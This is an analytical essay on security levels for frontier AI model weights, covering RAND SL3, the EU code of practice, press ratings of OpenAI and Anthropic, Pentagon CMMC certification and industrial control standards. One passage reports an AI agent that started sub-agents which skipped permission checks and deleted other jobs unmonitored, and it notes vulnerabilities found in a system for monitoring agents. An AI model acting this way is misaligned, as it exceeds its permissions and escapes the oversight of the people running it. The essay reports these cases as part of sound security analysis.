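The European Union also had to choose between listing measures and specifying an outcome, though it could eventually impose fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk", to protect them adequately against theft. A code of practice sets out one way of doing so. Independent chairs led the drafting, and about 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics and governments. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs describe the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

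A 2025 draft of the code asked for SL3, as did the draft before it, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Under the second draft, signatories commit to stopping highly motivated and well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It only encourages SL4 or above, for companies that expect states to attack them. The drafters explain that they specified a level they believed appropriate because people had asked for more concrete measures, and that they expected feedback on it. The draft code, which was meant for demonstrating compliance with the law, referred to a RAND benchmark within a year of RAND's warning that its benchmarks were not a compliance regime.

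The second draft also has its own list of measures, under which companies would keep a register of every device that holds weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, check the backgrounds of people with access, and have an accredited outsider review security frequently. One proposed indicator is the share of copies of the weights with all these protections, with a target of 100 per cent. The list omits RAND's SL3 requirement for two independent security layers. A company would have had to satisfy two overlapping lists, with no rule for what to do where they differed.

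Three months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) changed "benchmark" to "goal" and dropped the numerical indicators. Signatories would meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and go on to higher goals such as SL4 or SL5 where the detailed measures called for it. DeepMind made the same choice when it adopted RAND's goals rather than RAND's measures. Specifying goals lowers the risk of box-ticking, but it leaves the regulator to judge what counts as "equivalent" to an outcome that nobody can observe directly.

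METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows what a company policy following the third draft might look like. It commits the company to "the RAND SL3 security goal" for models that are dangerous in cyberattacks, but to "RAND SL3 standards" for models that help with biological and chemical weapons. The difference is probably unintentional, but a goal and a standard require different evidence, and if careful specialists switch between the terms within a few pages, busy compliance departments will too. The sample also commits the company to "SL4+" security before it develops a model that can largely automate AI research, then notes that measures for SL4 and above have not yet been developed. A company that adopted this text could keep that commitment only by delaying such a model until the measures exist. That might be the right thing to do, but a signatory should know that it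 is agreeing to this.

### Attackers in place of a level

The final July 2025 code does not require SL3. Under Measure 6.1, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), signatories "will define a goal that specifies the threat actors" their security should protect against. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* lists insider threats among the matters the code covers. METR's updated sample policy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), replaces the reference to SL3 with a description of the attackers.

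The drafters explained why they added a security level but not why they removed it. The principles at the front of the third draft suggest some possible reasons. They say that measures should avoid unnecessary proxies, resist circumvention, adapt as technology changes, and allow other methods that achieve equal or better safety. SL3 fits poorly with most of these principles. It is a proxy for a statement about attackers, and since the legal duty is to provide adequate protection, a company might argue that reaching SL3 fulfils that duty even for a model that governments badly want to steal. A fixed reference to a 2024 report would also become outdated, and the EU does not control whether RAND revises it. However, the principles also say that companies should clearly understand how to meet each measure, which is presumably why the drafters included the level.

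The drafters kept the part of RAND's scale that its experts found easiest to explain, the link between protection and a class of attacker, but lost a common minimum. Suppose one company aims to stop organised criminals and all insiders, while another aims to stop organised criminals but only insiders without special access to the weights. Under the third draft, a regulator could have told the second company that its goal fell short of SL3. Under the final code, the regulator must argue that the goal is inadequate for that model, which takes longer and gives the company more room to dispute it.

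The loss is partly made up by what signatories have to show. For each model, they write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the report's security section must cover four matters:

- the security goal, including the attackers it names;
- every security measure the company has put in place;
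- how the measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, for which the code gives RAND's report as an example;
- a justification for any departure from the measures listed in the code's appendices, explaining how the alternative achieves the same objective.

This arrangement handles the conflict between false precision and box-ticking better than DeepMind's framework or the earlier drafts. The company must state an outcome, so completing the list of measures is not enough. It must also account for the listed measures, so it can't rely on an outcome that nobody can test. If it uses unusual protections, it can explain them without pretending to have followed the list. RAND's report again serves roughly its intended purpose, as guidance that helps to explain a decision.

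Under the code, a company's Model Report must also include available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. It must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, although the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days. The only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires. Companies generally have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

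The public sees much less. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies publish only high-level summaries, and only when this is needed to reduce risks. This is defensible because a full description of a company's defences would help thieves. But outsiders may no longer be able to make the sort of comparison Nevo made in 2025, because each company can describe its attackers in its own words, in a document outsiders cannot read. A plain public statement that a company aims for SL3, with the attackers it has in mind, would still be useful.

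### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require a developer to restrict or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53.

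These powers are for enforcing the Act, not the code or RAND's scale. Signing the code does not prove compliance, as the preamble to the third draft made clear, and a company that has not signed can show by other means that it protects its models adequately. The Commission would have to establish that protection was inadequate, and neither a missed item on a list nor a disputed level would be enough on its own.

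The code gives the Commission more to check than a self-assessed level would. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it, and the code expressly includes the theft of weights and a model copying itself to outside systems. If a company lists insiders among the attackers it aims to stop and then reports that a departing engineer took the weights, the Commission can compare the incident with the company's stated goal, its security measures and any independent review, and ask which of them was wrong. One theft would not prove that the protection was inadequate, for the same reason that it would not disprove SL2, but the company would have to explain the theft to a regulator that can fine it. If nobody notices the theft, the company files no report, and the Commission must judge the goal and the measures from documents alone.

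## The December 2026 security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and described both as highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Under the EU code, by contrast, companies describe their security to a regulator, and the public sees only summaries.

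### Who rated the companies

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) retells the story and attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. It is less clear who carried out the reviews. EconoTimes names RAND only as the author of the standards the reviewers used. According to Faisal, Anthropic objects that RAND itself made the assessments, without access to the company's internal systems. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, describes new assessments carried out "at" the two companies, which suggests the reviewers were given access.

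RAND probably did work from outside, since Anthropic would know whether it had given reviewers access, although Anthropic also has an interest in playing down the result. Faisal's account doesn't identify who commissioned the reviews or what evidence they are based on, and it includes no comment from RAND. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

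The rating is consistent with two earlier estimates. In 2025 Lisa Thiergart put most AI companies between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from earlier in 2026, called the security of the leading companies broadly equivalent to SL3. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because all three estimates may be based on the same public facts and the same small circle of people.

### What an outsider can judge

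Brianna Rosen, once an official at the National Security Council in the White House, has examined how well the two companies protect themselves. She told the *Financial Times* that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She added that SL3 is well below what a company needs to defend against a state like China. Her claim about SL3 follows from RAND's definition of the level, and Anthropic does not dispute it. Her rating of the two companies is harder to establish, and Anthropic's objection about access applies mainly to that rating.

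Suppose, with invented figures, that the SL3 list has 20 measures and that an outsider can check a random eight of them. If a company lacks two measures, there is about a one in three chance (12/20 × 11/19) that both are among the twelve the outsider cannot see, so the company appears to have everything. If it lacks ten, the chance that the outsider sees none of the gaps is less than one in a thousand. An outsider can therefore tell a company far below a level from one close to it, but will often fail to tell a company at the level from one just below. "At or just below" is about as exact a rating as this method allows.

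Outsiders can also rate a company too low, because companies keep many of their defences secret and a reviewer may count a secret measure as missing. Anthropic could therefore reasonably question its placement just below SL3, but it has much weaker grounds for questioning whether it falls short of SL4, because that gap is large enough for outsiders to see.

Rosen's remedies target the larger gap. According to Mehta, she wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. She accepts that this could slow model development. RAND lists a completely isolated network only at SL5, so these are steps towards stopping states. A company that only wanted to complete SL3 could do without some of them. Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialised help.

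Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, put more of the responsibility on the companies. She pointed to a mismatch between what they say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Her argument applies whether the companies are at SL3 or just under it, but the difference would matter under a law that followed her advice and used RAND's scale.

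*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in late November that OpenAI and Anthropic were already recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter state attackers. The hiring shows that both companies take these attackers seriously, but it is not evidence of how well they could stop them.

### Anthropic's description of its own security

Anthropic had published much of the substance of the rating almost four months earlier, in its second risk report, which was released on 14 August 2026 and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog, summarises the report's appendix on protecting model weights. Much as in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies, but not sophisticated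 insiders or states that chain together software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard for stopping those two groups and, according to Faisal's review, that it is investing heavily to get there.

This largely supports Rosen, because RAND does not exclude sophisticated insiders from SL3. Anthropic offers no assurance of stopping such an insider, though the insider would not necessarily succeed.

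Anthropic's statement about other developers also weakens its objection to the reviews. Anthropic presumably has no access to its competitors' internal systems, yet it is confident that none of them could stop these attackers. That judgement is credible because developers' defences fall so far short of what stopping these attackers would require. For the same reason, an outside reviewer could credibly place Anthropic below SL4.

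The rating and the risk report leave a reader with quite different information.

| What a reader might ask | "At or just below SL3" | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the security stop organised criminals? | Probably | Anthropic designed it to |
| Does it stop sophisticated insiders? | Unclear | Out of scope |
| Does it stop states with new methods of attack? | No assurance | Out of scope |
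| Which measures are in place? | Not stated | Ten, with some details withheld |
| Is the problem getting harder? | Not stated | Yes, for three reasons |
| How does OpenAI compare? | About the same | Also short of the higher bar |
| Who made the judgement? | Outside reviewers, apparently RAND | Anthropic |

The ten measures include approval by two people before anyone gains access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and limits on how fast data can leave. The limits on data resemble a measure that RAND introduces at SL4, so Anthropic may have part of a higher level while it lacks part of SL3, which a single number can't show. The risk report is also incomplete, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying the six, so a reader can't tell which measures to discount.

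Anthropic gives three reasons why protecting weights is becoming harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. AI models improve faster than defences do, which helps attackers. And stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly or by making it harder to train a copy on a model's answers. Progress on one safeguard can therefore increase the number of attackers who test another, so a company that stays at the same level for a year could still become more likely to have its weights stolen.

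The report's descriptions of incidents are even more useful for finding weaknesses. In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, and Anthropic learned of the problem only because of the deletions. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. The rating of 3 gives at most a vague indication of this specific gap in the defences against insiders.

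Reviewers with inside access can also find problems that outside raters can't. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. If Anthropic thinks a review without access is unfair, it could invite a similar test of how it protects its weights.

Such openness exposes a company to criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi is grateful that Anthropic disclosed a good deal it did not have to, some of it alarming. In December Faisal used the same disclosures to rebut Anthropic's objection to the rating. Google DeepMind likewise drew criticism when it named a security level, while OpenAI, which named none, avoided it. An outside rating at least exposes companies to criticism more evenly, since it applies whether or not a company has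 been candid.

### From "just below" to "required"

Anthropic's admission about weight security got less attention in August than the security ratings did in December. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the general level of risk and an unreleased model. In December, outlets in English, Hebrew and Urdu reported the ratings within two days.

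The ratings drew press coverage for reasons besides the numerical level. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) mentions no level in its headline or summary, so the names of the companies and of China were evidently enough for a story. The timing also helped, because the NSA had warned on 2 December that AI companies' recent discoveries threatened some forms of encryption.

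But unlike a long technical account, the number put two rival companies on one scale and showed that neither had reached the two higher levels, both meant for defending against state attackers. It also let Rosen make a short claim that anyone could compare with a published definition.

The coverage repeated the number more accurately than the wording around it. EconoTimes and Faisal kept "at or just below" level 3, and ynet's Hebrew wording means much the same. The body of Mehta's article dropped "just", which matters because a company at SL1 is also "at or below Level 3". The article's summary places both companies below the "required" Level 3 standard, which rules out their having reached it and adds a requirement that RAND never imposed.

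It isn't clear where "required" came from. An editor may have merged the rating with Neuberger's remark, quoted in the same article, that companies should be required to do more. The word misleads readers by making it look as if the companies had broken a rule and as if SL3 were enough. Rosen's point was that a company fully at SL3 would still be exposed to China.

Some outlets also misdescribed what the rating was about. The summary in Express News' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems* (2026), published in Urdu, places the possible weaknesses in the companies' advanced AI models. EconoTimes separates a rating of the companies from a warning about their AI systems, but the only concern is how well each company protects its weights. A model that behaves perfectly can still be easy to steal. ynet explains this better than most, saying that the worry is theft of the models themselves, not a leak of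 users' conversations.

The encryption story added to the confusion because several accounts placed the rating beside the NSA's warning. Faisal noted that an adversary might steal the discoveries or make them independently. But such discoveries are research secrets, which RAND grades on a separate scale in its follow-up, so "level 3" does not measure how well OpenAI and Anthropic guard everything they know.

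The accounts that gave a level all kept the same number, but they dropped or changed the qualifications "just" and "at" and the statement that the level applies to weights. This is a problem for RAND's reply to its critics, because the distinction between a planning scale and a pass mark also depends on qualifications. Two and a half years after RAND published its disclaimer, a news story's summary presented one of its levels as a requirement, probably unintentionally.

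### Auditors before standards

The ratings appeared as formal audits of AI companies approached. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026, describes a state law that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

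As reported, these are duties to have auditors and undergo audits, not to reach one of RAND's levels. The federal standards are not due until the end of January and could still refer to the levels.

The order of the federal deadlines makes this more likely. The companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so for a few weeks the auditors may have no fixed standard to audit against. Officials and companies already know RAND's scale, and newspapers have just used it to rate two of the six companies. Someone who has to write minimum standards for protecting weights by the end of January could easily settle on "SL3" and leave the details for later.

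An audit would answer Anthropic's objection if the auditor could inspect the company's internal systems. It would also make the exact point where SL3 begins matter much more. An auditor applying a minimum of SL3 has to decide whether the company passes, while a planner can work with "at or just below SL3" because the company should start on the slow measures for SL4 either way.

The auditor would therefore need rules for cases that RAND left to judgement, such as Anthropic's treatment of insiders. The auditor would have to decide whether a company meets a level defined by "crime syndicates or insiders" if it stops ordinary employees but makes no promise about sophisticated ones. A company that stood to fail would have good reason to argue for the lenient reading.

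## Pentagon contractor security: from self-assessed checklist to certification

For about eight years, American defence contractors mostly assessed their own cybersecurity against a government checklist. Federal inspectors then visited some of them and published their findings, so this case is a good test of the checklist objection.

The list, NIST SP 800-171, applies to "controlled unclassified information", meaning unclassified information that the government restricts, such as production details of a weapon part. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements, covering areas such as staff training, logins, visitors and encryption. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* that the Pentagon adopted the list in 2016 and that contractors have had to follow it since 2017. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a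 later programme for checking whether they do. RAND cites both in its SL3 benchmark, so an AI company working through that benchmark faces many of the same requirements as a maker of aircraft parts.

### What the inspectors found

For the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth $1 million or more. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company had no restricted information, or the company kept it on government networks. The other nine all had deficiencies, such as weak passwords, known but unfixed software flaws, and missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements, and did not always know which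 contractors held restricted information.

The next audit looked at ten universities and companies doing military research. DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) counted the failures:

- Five did not control the use of removable media such as USB sticks.
- Four did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords.
- Four left accounts open after long periods without use.
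- Three were slow to find and fix vulnerabilities.
- Two did not encrypt the hard drives of their workstations.

Again, the auditors blamed contracting officers who had not checked.

These samples are too small to give a failure rate for the industry, and the 2019 one was not random. The finding that every contractor failed is also less damning because the list is so long. If a careful company meets each requirement with a probability of 98 per cent, and the requirements are independent, its chance of meeting all 110 is 0.98 to the 110th power, or about 11 per cent. The length of the list does less to explain the 2022 failures, because the auditors tested only selected controls that they considered critical, such as multifactor authentication.

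The inspectors found that the contractors had accepted the list in their contracts and then left out parts of it. A company that had mechanically met every requirement would have been safer than the ones they visited. The audits therefore support the critics' suspicion of lists that nobody checks, but they are not evidence that companies neglect unlisted dangers because they are busy with listed ones.

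One dispute in the 2019 audit comes closer to the critics' main worry. The inspector general wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity. The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer refused, saying federal rules prohibited such demands. The inspector general read the same rules as allowing stricter requirements where they were warranted. If the office was right, the list of minimum measures was also a maximum, and the Pentagon could not ask for more even when its own auditors thought the minimum too weak.

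### A score that can fall below zero

From late 2020, the Pentagon wanted a score from contractors seeking new work. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the Pentagon thinks the gap matters. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203.

Under CMMC, a company with gaps can get a conditional status if it scores at least 88 out of 110 (80 per cent), but it must then close the gaps within 180 days. The gaps must also be minor. Apart from some weaknesses in encryption, a company may postpone only some of the one-point requirements.

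Two invented contractors show why the second condition is needed.

| | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements not met | Multifactor authentication, fixing known software flaws, protection against malicious software | Fifteen smaller ones, such as locking idle screens and barring the reuse of old passwords |
| Deduction | 3 × 5 = 15 | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| Score | 95 | 95 |
| Conditional status | No | Yes, if the rules allow it to postpone all fifteen |

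A criminal with one stolen password could probably log in to Contractor A's network and move around in it using old, well-known flaws. Contractor B is untidy, but attacking it would be harder. An official who saw only the two scores would think the companies equally secure. The rule for conditional status distinguishes them because it depends on which requirements are missing. It can't distinguish two companies that each lack a different five-point requirement, although one gap may be far more dangerous than the other for the network in question.

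The weights are still an improvement on RAND's benchmarks, which do not rank the measures within a level, but they are just as much a matter of judgement. Nobody has measured whether one missing five-point safeguard does as much harm as five missing one-point safeguards. A score of 95 looks more exact than "SL3" but is not based on better evidence.

The larger problem was that contractors calculated the scores themselves. MORSE Corp, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the US Department of Justice, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142, and the company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The difference was 246 points on a 313-point scale. Because each missing requirement deducts at most five points, a score of −142 means that the company had not met at least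 51 of the 110 requirements.

MORSE paid $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who knowingly make false claims for payment. Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 over a score of 98. The government alleged that the score was for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, and so covered none of the systems on which researchers handled defence information. The corporation settled without a finding of liability.

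Hive Systems, a security vendor, points out in *Update on the CMMC Pause* that liability in these cases comes from the false statement itself, whether or not anyone breaks in. The government therefore does not have to wait for a theft it might never detect. But both cases began with lawsuits by whistleblowers. A company whose staff keep quiet, or don't know how to calculate the score, can report a wrong number for years. Two settlements are too few to show how common false scores are, but they do show that a contractor could report a near-perfect score while failing to meet about half the checklist, and that the Pentagon's own procedures did not catch it.

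### Certification in three levels

Congress had already required a stricter, consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon set up CMMC that year. Contractors complained that the first version was complicated and expensive, so the Pentagon simplified it and completed the new rule in October 2024. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit of the programme, describes three levels.

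| CMMC level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110 and 24 more | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

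CMMC levels do not correspond to RAND's, because they are based on how sensitive the information is, while RAND's are based on the attacker's capability. The 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 are only one part of the list for SL3, so a company with a Level 2 certificate could still be far from SL3.

The Level 3 requirements come from a companion document, NIST SP 800-172, which contains 35 recommendations for protecting information against capable, persistent attackers. The Pentagon made 24 of them compulsory for some contracts, then decided that government assessors should check compliance. NIST did not need to revise the recommendations, because the Pentagon, as the customer, had the money and authority to make them conditions for winning work.

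RAND describes its benchmarks as guidance, but later users likewise do not have to treat them that way. The Pentagon's experience suggests that once a buyer relies on a checklist, someone has to decide who verifies compliance, and that without a decision the default is self-assessment, the arrangement under which MORSE reported a score of 104.

### The price of checking

Certification has been hard to supply. According to GAO, by December 2025 the programme had 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. The organisations must also pass a Level 2 assessment by the Pentagon's centre. Another 14 had passed but were not yet authorised, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed.

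The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies. If 60,000 of them needed an outside assessment every three years, that would be 20,000 assessments a year. Each of the 92 assessment organisations would have to complete about 217 a year, or more than four a week, and each assessment involves reading policies, interviewing staff and testing security measures. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100. AI companies that have promised to hire outside auditors will be few by comparison, but they need auditors who understand both state attackers and AI computing clusters, who are probably even scarcer.

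Pentagon officials told GAO that they could manage shortages by granting waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage, and that enough of them could defeat the purpose of verifying contractors' security. It recommended that the Pentagon write down the outside factors that threatened the programme and plan for them, and the Pentagon agreed.

The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, of which about $31,000 goes to the assessors and the rest covers preparation, documents and staff time. The estimate leaves out the cost of meeting the requirements, because contractors should have met them years ago. The US Small Business Administration puts the total, including that cost, at up to about $594,000. At that upper figure, the assessors' fee is about 5 per cent of the total and the whole assessment about 17 per cent,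 so most of the money goes on security that the company had already promised.

Companies' own answers are consistent with the official estimates. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarises press reports on 997 responses to a Pentagon questionnaire, finds that respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over what they had to protect, and that some also complained about assessment fees. Hive Systems sells help with CMMC, so it has an interest in the requirements surviving.

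This defence of certification is weaker for newcomers. A firm bidding for its first defence contract has broken no earlier promise, and it may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it has earned anything. Large contractors have made matters worse by demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that handle no restricted information, in case they do later. CSIS compares this to buying insurance. It's a reasonable precaution for each large contractor, but it extends Level 2 to companies that the Pentagon had expected to need only Level 1. Official labels seem to attract this kind of use because demanding one is easier than working out what a particular supplier needs.

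### The suspension of July 2026

CMMC began to enter contracts on 10 November 2025, and its first phase relied on self-assessment. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to get an outside certificate before they could compete for work. The Pentagon suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026 and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme.

The main reason for the suspension was the burden on small companies. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes the suspension memo, in which the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, calls the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. MeriTalk reported that she also cited a severe shortage of assessors.

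In September Davies added an argument familiar to critics of security levels, telling a conference that "compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She said that an assessment captures one moment while threats keep changing, and that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a production line running during an attack. Both points are fair. GAO had found a related weakness: the programme still uses the 2020 edition of the NIST list, although NIST issued a new one in May 2024. Changing editions could take up to a year of work on training and examinations. Such a list is slow to change because assessors must apply it uniformly, but a planner can start using a better one the day it appears.

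The argument that compliance falls short of security does not justify the interim arrangement, however. During the pause, contractors still have to meet the same NIST list, but they assess themselves, and the government checks only a selected few. The Pentagon has removed most of the outside checking, which leaves even less assurance that contractors are secure. Davies said that assessors had asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and she conceded that it still had to work that out.

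Others defend the programme more broadly. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, former Pentagon chief information officer Arrington (2026) argues that this is the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations but calls CMMC's market-based approach the opposite of bureaucracy. Davies, however, reported that more than half of over 1,100 respondents favoured the pause and some degree of reform. The respondents include many companies that would have had to pay for certificates, which weakens the endorsement.

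It isn't entirely clear how much of the certification requirement still applies in the meantime, which matters to contractors deciding whether to spend $102,000. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) describes an instruction to remove outside and Level 3 assessments from current solicitations and contracts. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), thinks the Pentagon may still require an outside assessment at its discretion under the first phase.

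Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes. According to Hive Systems, they include clearer marking of restricted information, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a move to the newer NIST edition. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form. By 30 October the Pentagon had approved none of this and had set no new date.

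A narrower restart would be sensible. The Pentagon could send its few assessors to the contractors with the most sensitive information and inspect others at random. If it inspected 5 per cent of self-assessed contractors each year, a contractor with a false score would have about a 23 per cent chance of being inspected within five years (1 − 0.95⁵). With a large enough penalty, that might keep most companies honest, at one-twentieth of the cost of inspecting everyone annually. It would do little about honest companies that misunderstand the checklist.

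### AI security in the 2026 defence act

Congress has asked the Pentagon to extend this system to AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, calls for a framework of cyber and physical security for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework is to address risks such as theft, tampering and insider threats. Congress wanted the Pentagon to build it on existing programmes, naming CMMC as one, so that AI companies would not face an entirely separate regime.

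The Pentagon owed Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. Less than a month later, it suspended the part of CMMC that brings in outside assessors. The AI framework therefore has a list to build on but, for now, no working system for checking that companies follow it. Neither CSIS nor Harper mentions the AI framework when describing the review. Davies mentioned frontier AI models in September, but as a source of faster attacks on contractors, not as something contractors must protect.

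The NIST list would in any case be a weak basis for protecting model weights, because it was designed for documents and ordinary office networks. An AI company could score the full 110 points and still keep its weights where any researcher authorized to use the system could download them.

The Pentagon could fill that gap by adding RAND's measures for weights, or by naming SL3 in a contract. If an AI company then knowingly made a false claim to meet SL3 to win the work, the False Claims Act could apply despite RAND's disclaimer. Prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that the company's system was unlikely to stop a crime syndicate, but much easier to prove that it lacked multifactor authentication. The company's lawyers would therefore probably advise it to address the items on the list first.

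## Industrial control security: separating target, capability and achieved levels

An AI company that calls itself "SL4" might mean that it is aiming for SL4, that it has bought equipment good enough for SL4, or that its installed system meets SL4. Engineers who secure factories and power plants have a separate term for each meaning. The terms come from ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run valves, assembly lines and turbines. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop the series together. RAND cited it as an example of a framework that puts concreteness ahead of flexibility.

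### Three kinds of level

Like RAND's scale, the standards define each level by the attacker it should stop. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) summarises the four definitions.

| Industrial level | Type of violation | Attacker's means and resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| SL2 | Intentional | Simple means, few resources | Generic | Low |
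| SL3 | Intentional | Sophisticated means, moderate resources | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| SL4 | Intentional | Sophisticated means, extended resources | Specific to industrial control | High |

The industrial levels do not match RAND's levels of the same number. RAND's SL1 is meant to stop amateur hackers, whereas the industrial SL1 does not cover deliberate attacks. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) therefore recommends that components meet at least SL2. It adds that SL1 components may not support the authentication methods needed to connect securely to office and cloud systems.

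Engineers first divide a plant into zones, each with a single set of security requirements. They then distinguish three kinds of level:

- **Target level:** what a zone needs, according to the owner's risk assessment.
- **Capability level:** the most that the equipment can provide if engineers install and configure it correctly.
- **Achieved level:** what the installed system provides under the conditions at the site.

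For example, a pump controller may be able to require a separate password for every operator. If the whole shift shares one password, the controller's capability is unchanged, but the achieved level is lower.

Not every component has to reach the target level. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the series that covers requirements for whole systems, allows other equipment to make up for a weak component, as long as the designers document the substitution. For instance, an old controller with no password function could sit behind a gateway that checks every user.

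### Seven values instead of one

Engineers can also write each kind of level as a list of seven values, called a vector, with one value for each of the standards' "foundational requirements": identifying users and devices, controlling what they may do, protecting the system's integrity, keeping data confidential, restricting where data flows, responding to events in time, and keeping resources available.

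Braband gives the example (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2), a zone that needs very strong identification (4) but little confidentiality (1). Confidentiality often matters less in a safety system, and encrypting all of the system's data can complicate testing and maintenance. If the owner had to choose a single level and chose 4, the zone would get the encryption anyway.

Each of the seven requirements can take four values, so there are 4⁷, or 16,384, possible vectors. Many pairs of vectors cannot be ranked. For example, a zone with 3 for identification and 1 for integrity is neither higher nor lower than a zone with 1 for identification and 3 for integrity.

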